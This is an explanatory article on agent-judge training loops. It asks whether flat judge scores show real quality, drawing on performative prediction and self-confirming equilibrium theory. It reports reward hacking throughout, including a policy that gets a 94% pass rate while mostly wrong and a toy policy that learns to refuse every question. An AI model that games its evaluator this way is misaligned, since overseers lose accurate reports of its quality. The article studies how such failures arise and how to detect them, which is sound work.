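# Stable judge scores and exploited equilibria in agent-judge training loops

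## What is an agent-judge loop, and what does it mean for its scores to stop changing?

An agent-judge loop trains a language model by using an automated judge's scores of the model's outputs as the reward. Developers use it when no program can check the outputs directly and paying people to read every one would cost too much. The model being trained is the *policy*, or agent. The *judge* is the model that scores its outputs, and the *score stream* is the sequence of those scores over training or later use.

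Suppose a company has trained a maths tutor in this way. A dashboard plots the share of the tutor's answers that the judge passes. The share rose at first, reached 0.94 and has stayed there for weeks, and no alarm has gone off. Such dashboards are common. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes products in which a language model scores each interaction, a chart tracks the rolling average, and an on-call team gets a page when the average falls.

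The line may be level because the tutor has become good and few mistakes remain to correct. Or training may have led the tutor to a style of wrong answer that the judge passes, and no other style earns more. The figure of 0.94 comes from a real experiment of the second kind. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model whose judge passed 94% of its answers when about 20% were correct. Since a level line fits both explanations, the problem is how much anyone can infer from it about quality or safety.

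### One round of the loop

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this loop in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using about 117,000 user instructions as prompts. At each training step, the policy, in one case a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt in a batch. The judge read each response with its prompt and returned a score from 0 to 9. A training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then adjusted the policy's parameters before the next batch. The longest runs lasted 1,200 steps and took about 120 hours.

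GRPO turns the score r_i of each response into an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The advantage depends only on how a response's score compares with the other seven, not on whether the response was good. If all eight responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the policy, whether the responses are all excellent or all wrong in a way the judge misses.

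Many recipes add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this training began. The algorithm subtracts λ·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the score of response y to prompt x, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and the reference policy assign to that response. A large coefficient λ keeps the policy close to the reference. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from the penalty and left it out by default.

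The word "judge" covers two kinds of machinery. One is a reward model, a network that somebody has trained to output a score. The other is a general language model with a prompt that asks for a verdict. What they share is the lack of any guarantee, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, build their vocabulary on that point: they reserve "verifier" for evaluators that come with soundness guarantees, such as a formal proof checker, and use "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators that come without them. (They also reserve "agent" for a model that acts repeatedly through tools. Here the word means any policy in the loop, including one that answers a single question.)

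An example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) illustrates the missing guarantee. Wang trained small models on grade-school word problems, using judges that were given the problem and the proposed solution but not the reference answer. The judges had to reply Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly they favoured Yes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a Qwen model several times the size of the policy, accepted the solution with a score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

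### Frozen judges, human labels and machine verdicts

In some designs, the developers update the judge as well as the policy before the next round starts. These designs differ in where the developers get the information they use to update the judge.

Wang used a *frozen judge*, meaning that the judge's parameters and the question it was asked stayed the same while the policy changed over 150 to 250 steps. A frozen judge's scores remain comparable throughout training, but any error it makes at the start also persists, so the policy has the whole run to learn to exploit it.

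In the second design, people keep *retraining the judge on human labels*. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed an early version called "iterated online RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which researchers train the best policy they can, have crowdworkers compare its outputs, and use the comparisons for the next round. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes doing this weekly. The argument for the extra labelling is that training moves the policy away from the outputs the judge learned from, so after enough steps the judge is scoring text unlike anything in its training data. Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs bring the judge's training data back in line with the text it scores.

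*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the sequence. The latest policy writes pairs of responses, a labeller marks the better of each pair, the developers train a new reward model on the labels, and the policy trains against that model. Over four rounds, the policy exploited the judge's quirks less and less, though a small amount of exploitation remained. The labeller was a larger reward model standing in for people, so the result shows what consistent and plentiful labels can do, and labels from real crowdworkers may not work as well. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) compares offline training, where the reward model is trained only once, with periodic retraining and with an online method that updates the policy and reward model a little at a time as labels arrive. Retraining more often gives better policies but requires training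 more models.

The third design trains the judge on *a model's own verdicts or another model's*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large current example, which drops the separate reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the same network writes responses and judges them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together with only a small set of human annotations. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) also gives one network both roles, and part of the reward for judging depends on how consistent the reports are under a chosen rubric. Rewarding consistency is reasonable, but it does not by itself make the judge correct, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

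These designs overlap in practice. Liu and colleagues trained their judges on the verdicts of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then froze them before policy training began. A judge can also change while its parameters stay fixed. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the scoring rubric constant within a stage, and between stages it shifts weight toward the criteria that the policy keeps failing. What a level score means depends on whether the scoring standard could have changed during the period plotted. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish loops that improve a system against a fixed external evaluator from loops that also change the criteria for improvement. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey in the first group.

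### True quality and reward hacking

*True quality* is what the developers want the judge to measure. In Wang's experiment, it is agreement with the answer key. For an essay or a piece of advice, the closest measure is the assessment of a careful human with enough time. Such assessments are expensive and sometimes disputed, which is why developers use an automated judge.

*Reward hacking* means raising the judge's score without a matching rise in true quality. This definition is broader than the best-known formal one, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls a pair of reward functions "hackable" if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner, but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns one point of reward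 and has a true value of one. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns no reward but has a true value of two, so the robot's reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Their definition requires a strict reversal, so a policy whose judge score rises while its true accuracy stays flat would not by itself meet it. But a rising pass rate with no gain in accuracy already misleads someone watching a dashboard about progress, so a broader definition is more useful here. The definition used here is narrower in another respect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a learned reward from tampering with test suites or the environment where code runs, and the first is the main concern in an agent-judge loop.

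Some of the wrong answers from Wang's policy scored above the group average, so GRPO made similar answers more probable, and over many steps they became more common. This kind of "hacking" doesn't require a plan, and the policy did not have to represent the judge or its weakness.

### Fixed points, honest and exploited

A *fixed point* is a state of policy and judge that the next round of training leaves unchanged. If the judge is frozen, only the policy has to stop changing, but if the judge also learns, both do, because a new judge would change the policy again. Training samples prompts and responses at random, so the parameters always vary slightly, and in practice a fixed point means no change beyond that variation. A similar concept is the performatively stable model in the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that influence the data they later learn from.

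A policy can also stop changing because nobody is training it. If the company has shipped its tutor and turned off training, the parameters are fixed, so a level pass rate is no evidence of where further training would have led.

An *exploited equilibrium* is a fixed point at which high scores come mainly from the judge's errors. The word "mainly" is needed because every judge makes some errors. Suppose the judge passes 94 of the tutor's 100 answers. If 92 of the 100 are correct, at most 8 of the passes are mistakes, and the equilibrium is not exploited even though the judge is imperfect. If only 20 are correct, at least 74 of the passes are mistakes, and a judge that caught them all would pass at most 20 answers.

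Wang and Huang (2026) describe the closest published idea to an exploited equilibrium in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove that, under assumptions that include limited effort and an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality, an optimised agent puts too little effort into the aspects left out. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and that patching individual faults will not remove it. Their equilibrium is the solution to a single optimisation problem with no training rounds, and an agent at that solution may still do decent work. An exploited equilibrium is a stronger condition because it requires that training has settled and that most of the score comes from errors.

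### Three things that can stand still

A quantity is *stationary* if its distribution does not change over time, even if individual values vary. Tosses of a fair coin are stationary, for example, because the probability of heads is the same on every toss. In an agent-judge loop, three things could stop changing: the policy's parameters, the distribution of its outputs, and the distribution of the judge's scores.

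If the agent's parameters stop changing while the judge, the distribution of prompts and the sampling settings stay fixed, the distribution of the agent's outputs stays fixed too. The judge applies the same rule to those outputs, so the distribution of scores also stops changing.

Stable scores do not imply stable outputs, and stable outputs do not imply stable parameters. Swapping two units inside a layer of the network, together with their connections, changes the parameters but leaves the outputs exactly the same. This is harmless, but a change in outputs that leaves the scores the same may not be. Suppose that in week 1 the tutor gives 1,000 answers, of which the judge passes 940, and 900 of those are correct. In week 6 the judge again passes 940 of 1,000, but only 300 of those are correct. If the judge only passes or fails answers, the pass rate fully determines the distribution of scores,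 so the scores in the two weeks are statistically identical even though the number of correct answers among those passed has fallen by two thirds. The reward does nothing to prevent this decline, because an accepted wrong answer earns as much as an accepted right one.

Outputs can change abruptly in the middle of a run. In one of Wang's settings, the policy marked its final answer with the expected string of hash signs in 73 to 95% of its training answers during the first 50 steps. Over the next 50 steps, the share was 2% or less. Wang did not log how often the judge accepted test answers in that setting, so we don't know whether the scores stayed stable during the change.

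With graded scores, the average can stay level while the distribution changes. If every answer gets a 7 one week, and half get a 5 and half get a 9 the next, the mean is 7 in both weeks. A level average is therefore weaker evidence of stability than a stationary distribution of scores, which is weaker evidence than stationary outputs.

The argument so far assumes that the judge stays the same. If the judge can change, an unchanged policy no longer guarantees unchanged scores. Li points out that a judge is often a model behind another company's interface, and an unannounced new version can shift the scores of a product that nobody has touched. Changes in the judge and the policy can also cancel out, so flat scores can hide improvement as well as decline. For example, if a rubric puts more weight on whatever the policy is currently failing, the policy could improve steadily and still earn the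 same average score because the test gets harder at the same rate.

### Drift detectors

Few teams judge by eye whether a score line is level. A *drift detector* is a statistical procedure that raises an alarm when a stream's distribution seems to have changed. Drift detectors come from work on data streams. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of payment fraud, where fraudsters invent new tricks, honest customers adopt new ways to pay, and a model trained on last year's patterns becomes outdated. To find out whether the underlying distribution has changed, which *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes as the purpose of detection, a detector tests whether new data differ from an earlier stretch called the *reference window*. Some methods keep the reference window fixed and move only the window of new data, as *A comprehensive analysis of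 concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) describes. On the tutor's dashboard, the detector compares the judge's new scores with its old ones and does not use the answer key.

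## Does a stable point have to be a good one?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the theory of models that influence their own future data. In its example, a bank uses a model to predict loan defaults and charges more interest to customers the model rates as risky. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, and the next model learns from those defaults. A loop in which developers retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers has the same structure.

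Economists encountered this problem much earlier. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal, so at least one forecast satisfies p = R(p) and comes true after publication. The outcome it predicts may still be a bad one. For example, a forecast that either 5% or 80% of a bank's depositors will withdraw their savings could come true.

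### The distribution map

The *distribution map* D takes a model's parameters θ to the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying that model. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. The basic theory assumes that the map has no memory, so the same model produces the same data distribution whenever it is deployed.

If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z, the model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces:

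PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it would itself produce. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss when all of them are tested on the data that the stable model produces.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one case, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the loss is the squared error. The stable model has θ = 0.25. It predicts 0.75, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts 0.83, but heads come up 77% of the time. Its average loss is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its prediction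 makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

### When retraining settles

In *repeated retraining*, the developers deploy the model θ_t, collect data from D(θ_t), and choose as θ_{t+1} the model with the lowest average loss on those data. The performatively stable models are exactly the fixed points of this procedure. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges under three conditions, each with its own constant:

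- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ. It curves upward at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ², so any given set of data has a single best model.
- The loss is β-smooth. When a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β. (Their version puts the same limit on how fast the slope changes as θ moves.)
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. When θ moves by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one would have to carry probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.

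If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a unique performatively stable point from any starting model. Two models one unit apart produce data that differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the average loss on those data differ by at most εβ. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, the two minima are at most εβ/γ apart. Because ε is below γ/β, this ratio is below 1, so each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. After k rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance.

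Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less. No stable point exists, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In another, the loss is βθz, which is linear in θ and so has no curvature, and the data sit at εθ. The model then jumps between 1 and −1 however small ε is. The theorem tells us when a loop will converge, but it puts no limit on how bad the model is when it does.

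### A loop that settles on the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the only stable point can be the worst model of all, even when every condition for convergence holds. In the one-parameter version of their example, deploying θ puts all the data at the single point z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

Suppose γ = β = 1, ε = 0.75, and θ can range from −10 to 10. Deploying a starting model of θ = 10 puts the data at 7.5. For data at z, the loss −θz + θ²/2 is lowest at θ = z, so retraining gives θ = 7.5. Deploying that model moves the data to 5.625, and retraining gives θ = 5.625. Each round multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ tends to 0.

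Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ². Lower risk is better, but this risk is highest at θ = 0, where retraining ends up.

| Round | θ | Data at 0.75θ | Deployed model's loss on these data | Retrained model's loss on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | −25.0 | −28.1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.63 | −14.1 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5.63 | 4.22 | −7.9 | −8.9 |
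| 5 | 2.37 | 1.78 | −1.41 | −1.58 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.42 | −0.079 | −0.089 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.0003 | −0.0003 |

Each retraining looks like an improvement at the time. On the data at 7.5, the old model has a loss of −25 and its replacement has a loss of −28.1. But deploying the replacement moves the data, and its loss rises to −14.1. Developers who test each new model only on the data they already have would approve every step of the decline. By round 20, the data shift by less than 0.01 per round, compared with almost 1.9 in the first, and the loss is at its worst possible value.

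The failure grows without limit as the range for θ widens, because the best available loss is −0.25 times the square of the range's end point. Miller and colleagues built this example to prove a point, so we can't infer from it how often real loops behave this way. In the coin example, the stable model was worse than the optimal one by less than 0.005.

An example from reinforcement learning falls in between. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to policies whose deployment changes the rewards or the behaviour of their environment. In one of its examples, a policy chooses action *a* with probability θ and action *b* otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*. Always choosing *b* is stable and yields ½ per step. Choosing *a* a quarter of the time yields an average of ½ + ε/8, or 0.525 when ε = 0.2. That better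 policy is not stable, because while it is in use the reward is 0.55 for *b* and 0.45 for *a*. Retraining therefore shifts the policy toward *b*, which removes the bonus that made *b* attractive. Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining with a strong enough quadratic penalty converges to a stable policy.

### The echo chamber

Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an online echo chamber, who hears her own ideas repeated and can't tell whether they would hold up elsewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the data at a stable point do not refute the claim that the model is optimal. Anyone can check for stability by collecting current data, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Checking for optimality is harder because current data generally carry no information about how another model would perform once deployed.

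In Miller's example, the data at the stable point are at 0, where a model θ has a loss of θ²/2. The deployed model, θ = 0, therefore has the lowest possible loss on those data and passes the check. The model θ = 10 has a loss of 50 on the same data, but if the developers deployed it, the data would move to 7.5 and its loss would fall to −25, the best attainable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a rival's performative risk into two parts that account for this reversal. The first is the rival's loss on current data, which *learning* reduces. The second is the change in that loss when deploying the rival moves the data, which they call *steering*. For θ = 10, the first part is 50 and the second is −75, but retraining minimizes only the first.

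If ε is 0.25 instead of 0.75, the performative risk becomes +0.25θ², so θ = 0 is now the best model instead of the worst. Retraining still converges to it, only faster, and the data again settle at 0. Someone who observes only the settled loop sees the same model and the same data in both cases, so further observation can't distinguish them. A single trial deployment of θ = 1 would, because its loss is −0.25 when ε is 0.75 and +0.25 when ε is 0.25, compared with 0 for the current model.

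Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in general terms in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. The data a model produces are enough to show that it is stable, but proving that it is optimal requires considering every possible model, each on the data it would produce. In general, neither property implies the other.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists have studied a closely related trap since the 1990s. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines such an equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. If the same play repeats, no player sees anything that contradicts his beliefs.

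Suppose a shop owner believes that her supplier would end their contract if she asked for a discount. She never asks, and each month the goods arrive at the old price, just as she expected. In fact, the supplier would agree to a discount. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player's strategy must be a best response to what the other would actually do, and her best response is to ask.

Retraining involves no beliefs in this sense, but each update would be correct if deploying the new model left the data unchanged. In Miller's example, deployment does change the data. The error is visible while θ is still falling, because each new model's loss after deployment differs from its loss on the old data. At the stable point the model stops changing, so this difference disappears and the error is no longer visible.

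A player can escape a bad self-confirming equilibrium by using knowledge from outside the game's history or by experimenting. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, develop a stricter version of the concept that uses information about payoffs. A shop owner who knew that the supplier made a good profit from her orders would doubt that the supplier would walk away. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, argue that players may never escape a bad equilibrium if they try too few actions outside their usual ones. Trying too few is the game-theoretic counterpart of never deploying θ = 1.

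It was hard to work out when such false beliefs are harmless. Levine and Fudenberg's original paper included a theorem on when a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Seventeen years later, *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gave a counterexample and a corrected theorem with a stricter condition.

### Stability without conditions on the data

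Two results from 2026 suggest that a loop which has settled need not be unusually well behaved, even though Perdomo's convergence theorem covers only loops in which the data respond weakly and smoothly to the model.

In practice, distribution maps are often discontinuous. For example, schools may give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and data from Wisconsin's public schools show a jump in actual graduation rates at that cutoff. With jumps like this, a stable model may not exist. Even when the map is continuous, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable if the data distribution responds strongly to the model.

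Farina and Perdomo (2026) get around both obstacles in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by letting the developers choose at random among several models each time they need a prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. An algorithm's *regret* is its total loss over T rounds minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and the theorem applies to any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than T. Choosing with equal probability among the T models that such an algorithm has deployed gives a performatively stable mixture for any distribution map, up to an error equal to the regret divided by T.

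The proof relies on the no-regret guarantee holding even if an adversary sees the current model before choosing that round's data. A population that reacts to the model, however erratically, cannot cause more regret than such an adversary could. Ordinary gradient descent has this guarantee when the loss is convex, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In the earlier case where retraining alternated between 0 and 1, retraining on the whole history instead of the latest round produces models that approach ½, which happens to be the performative optimum.

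Stability doesn't always lead to such a good outcome. In Miller's example, with θ between −10 and 10, a coin flip between the models 10 and −10 puts half the data at 7.5 and half at −7.5. This mixture is stable because its average loss is −25, while any single model θ would have averaged θ²/2 on the same data. Deploying θ = 0 every time is also stable, with a loss of 0. Both the best and the worst outcomes of this problem therefore count as stable, and gradient descent that starts at 10 moves toward 0, the worst one.

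In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number of models that developers must deploy. This matters because a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With d parameters and a permitted error of τ, their method needs about d·log(1/τ) deployments. Cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore roughly doubles the number of deployments, whereas a method whose error falls as 1/√T after T rounds would need 10,000 times as many rounds. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required.

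In the same paper, the method's mixtures satisfy a slightly stricter definition of stability. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the models in such a mixture is itself a single stable model. In Miller's example, the stricter definition excludes the coin flip between 10 and −10 and leaves only θ = 0.

A loop can reach stability whether the data respond to the model weakly or strongly, smoothly or in jumps. Because so many kinds of loop can settle, we can infer less about a particular loop from seeing it settle. These guarantees assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, which is not true of neural networks, so they don't prove that a language model's training will settle. But they remove any reason to treat settling as a mark of quality.

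### A signal from outside the loop

A more encouraging result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Hardt assumes that part of what the model learns from does not depend on the model. A video platform, for instance, predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the most promising ones prominently, which itself increases watch time. If f* is the part of watch time due to the video itself and f_t is the platform's current prediction, average watch time is

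a·f* + b·f_t

where a is the strength of the outside signal and b the strength of the feedback. With squared loss, the retrained model f_{t+1} equals this sum. Suppose the signal contributes 10% and the feedback 90%, so that a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Each round then removes a tenth of the remaining difference between f_t and f*, and after 22 rounds less than a tenth of the original difference is left. A weak signal wins in the end because it pushes in the same direction every round.

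If b is above 1, plain retraining diverges. Hardt shows that adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction makes retraining converge as long as b is below 1 + δ. It then converges to a multiple of f*, so the predictions have the wrong scale but still rank the videos correctly.

The correct ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. For example, two videos might have outside signals, a·f*, of 1.0 and 0.8, and feedback strengths of 0.2 and 0.5. Without a penalty, each prediction settles at the signal divided by one minus the feedback strength, which gives 1.25 and 1.6. The worse video therefore ranks higher at the stable point.

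Hardt also applies the idea to language models that train on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. If half of each round's data is real, the model's distance from the real distribution halves every round. If none of it is real, the model doesn't change, so every model, good or bad, is a fixed point, and stability is no evidence of quality. This last result assumes an idealised setting with unlimited data; with finite samples, such loops can degenerate.

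Fresh human labels could serve as the outside signal for a judge, which has no such signal if it learns only from its own verdicts. But "outside" means only that the signal does not depend on the model. If labellers consistently favour long answers, their preference for length is just as stable as their preference for correctness, and retraining will settle on a judge that favours both.

### When stable points are close to optimal

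In some loops, stability is nearly as good as optimality. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within a fixed distance of every performative optimum:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss and an ε-sensitive map. If the data barely respond to the model, ε is small and the stable model must be close to the best one, and the two are the same if the data don't respond at all.

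The bound is more informative when it is small relative to the range of possible models. In Miller's example L is 10, the largest allowed value of θ, so with ε = 0.75 the bound is 15. No model is more than 10 away from the stable point, so the bound excludes no models. With ε = 0.05 the bound falls to 1 and excludes nine tenths of the range. Miller and colleagues show that the bound in their example becomes uninformative once ε exceeds γ/(2β), while retraining converges as long as ε is below γ/β. Between those two values, retraining is guaranteed to converge, but the stable point is the worst possible model.

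To use the bound, developers need an estimate of ε. Hardt gives a way to measure the strength of feedback from two consecutive retraining steps, and the idea also works in Miller's example. There θ falls by 2.5 and then by 1.875, and the ratio of the second change to the first, 0.75, is exactly εβ/γ. Any ratio above 0.5 is a warning. The method works only while the model is still changing, because at the fixed point both changes are zero and their ratio is undefined. Records from before a loop settled can therefore contain information that later measurements of the undisturbed loop cannot provide.

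There is some reason to expect a large ε in an agent-judge loop. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns a higher score, so a small change in the judge could lead the policy to an entirely different style of answer. If so, the bound gives little assurance that a stable point is a good one.

### Whose loss is it?

Even a performatively optimal point can have poor true quality, because performative risk measures only the learner's own loss on the data that its deployment produces.

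A stable point can produce a policy that nobody would want. Suppose a judge predicts the rating, from 0 to 10, that a careful human would give each answer, and it predicts 3 for a bland refusal and 2 for everything else. A policy trained against it learns to refuse every question. Humans rate the refusals 3, so the judge's predictions are exactly right and its loss is zero. No judge can have a lower loss, so this one is both performatively stable and performatively optimal, even though it badly underrates the good answers that the policy never writes. The loop is not an exploited equilibrium, because the refusals' scores are accurate.

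If the learner is the policy, its loss is the negative of the judge's score. By this measure, Zhou's model, which is mostly wrong but has a 94% pass rate, does better than a model that is correct 85% of the time and has an 85% pass rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues note a link to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but they add that performative effects can arise without manipulation.

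A frozen judge gives any particular answer the same reward whichever policy is in use. Because the environment does not respond to the policy, a stable policy is also optimal in the terms of Mandal and colleagues, and the gap between stable and optimal policies in Miller's example disappears. The policy's high score can still come mostly from the judge's errors.

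## How can training settle while the judge is being gamed?

Training can settle on exploits in several ways. The easiest to work out in full has a frozen judge and a KL penalty.

### A frozen judge and a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let s(y) be the judge's score for output y. Training looks for the policy π that maximises the average score minus the penalty:

Σ π(y)·s(y) − λ·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

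The probabilities π(y) have to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation that handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, c. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

s(y) − λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ + c = 0

and solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy,

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(s(y)/λ) / Z

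where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the judge's score.

Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces how it reached reinforcement learning through control theory, and proves that the optimum is unique. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewrites the training objective as a constant minus λ times the KL divergence between π and π*, which gives another way to see that training stops at π*. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so any policy other than π* can still be improved.

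Suppose that 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs exploit a weakness in the judge. These exploits score 0.95, but their true quality is 0.1. The other outputs are honest, with a score and true quality of 0.7. Exploits score 0.25 higher, so the optimal policy multiplies their odds by exp(0.25/λ).

| λ | Factor on the odds of an exploit | Share of exploits | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
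| 0.1 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 148 | 13% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.036 | 1,037 | 51% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0.025 | 22,026 | 96% | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Each row is a fixed point with stationary scores. The judge's errors account for 87% of the mean score at λ = 0.025 and about 15% at λ = 0.05, so only the λ = 0.025 run is an exploited equilibrium. On a dashboard, both runs' scores level off, and the worse policy scores higher.

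The penalty stops the policy at 96% exploits instead of 100%. Exploits have become much more common than in the reference policy, so at λ = 0.025 the penalty subtracts 0.172 from their score of 0.95, leaving 0.778. Honest outputs have become rarer than in the reference policy, so the penalty adds 0.078 to their score of 0.70, which also gives 0.778. With the penalty included, no output scores higher than any other.

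A factor of two in λ, which developers choose by trial and error, can therefore separate a mostly honest policy from a mostly dishonest one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself creates the pressure toward a few high-reward outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. To tune λ against exploits, developers would need to know how common the exploits are and how much the judge overrates them, and with that knowledge they could repair the judge.

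No value of λ removes the exploits. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every output the reference policy can produce, and presents this as a safeguard against collapse onto a few outputs. But exploits are among those outputs, so they keep some probability too. A very large λ only returns them to their original 0.1%, and it also prevents honest improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as λ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference policy can produce.

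A judge that only passes or fails answers should be safer in theory. All accepted outputs get the same factor, exp(1/λ), so accepted right and wrong answers keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. If half of the reference policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, then 82% of the accepted answers are right however small λ becomes. But a real network can't match the ideal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with a small λ this mismatch favours policies that concentrate on a few accepted outputs. Those outputs may be wrong, because the reward is the same for every accepted answer.

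The formula also doesn't predict how long training takes to reach the optimum. When exploits make up 0.1% of outputs, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight outputs contains one, so scores may stay near 0.70 for a long time before they rise. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied which weakness a GRPO policy exploits first. It used a measure called exposure, which combines how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. Exposure identified the pattern exploited first in all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6. Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often didn't change which pattern was exploited first, but blocking the one with the highest exposure delayed exploitation and shifted it to another pattern.

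A rarer pattern that the judge accepts more often can later replace the pattern that dominated first, provided the policy keeps sampling the rarer one. Scores may therefore level off temporarily before training moves to a different fixed point, and waiting for them to settle doesn't rule this out.

### When the judge stops telling answers apart

Training can also stop because the judge no longer distinguishes between the policy's answers. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers, and these become scarce as the pass rate rises. If every answer has a 50% chance of passing, all the answers get the same verdict in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. This rises to 61% of groups at a 94% pass rate, the one on the tutor's dashboard, and to 92% of groups at a 99% pass rate. These percentages depend only on the pass rate, not on whether the passing answers are right.

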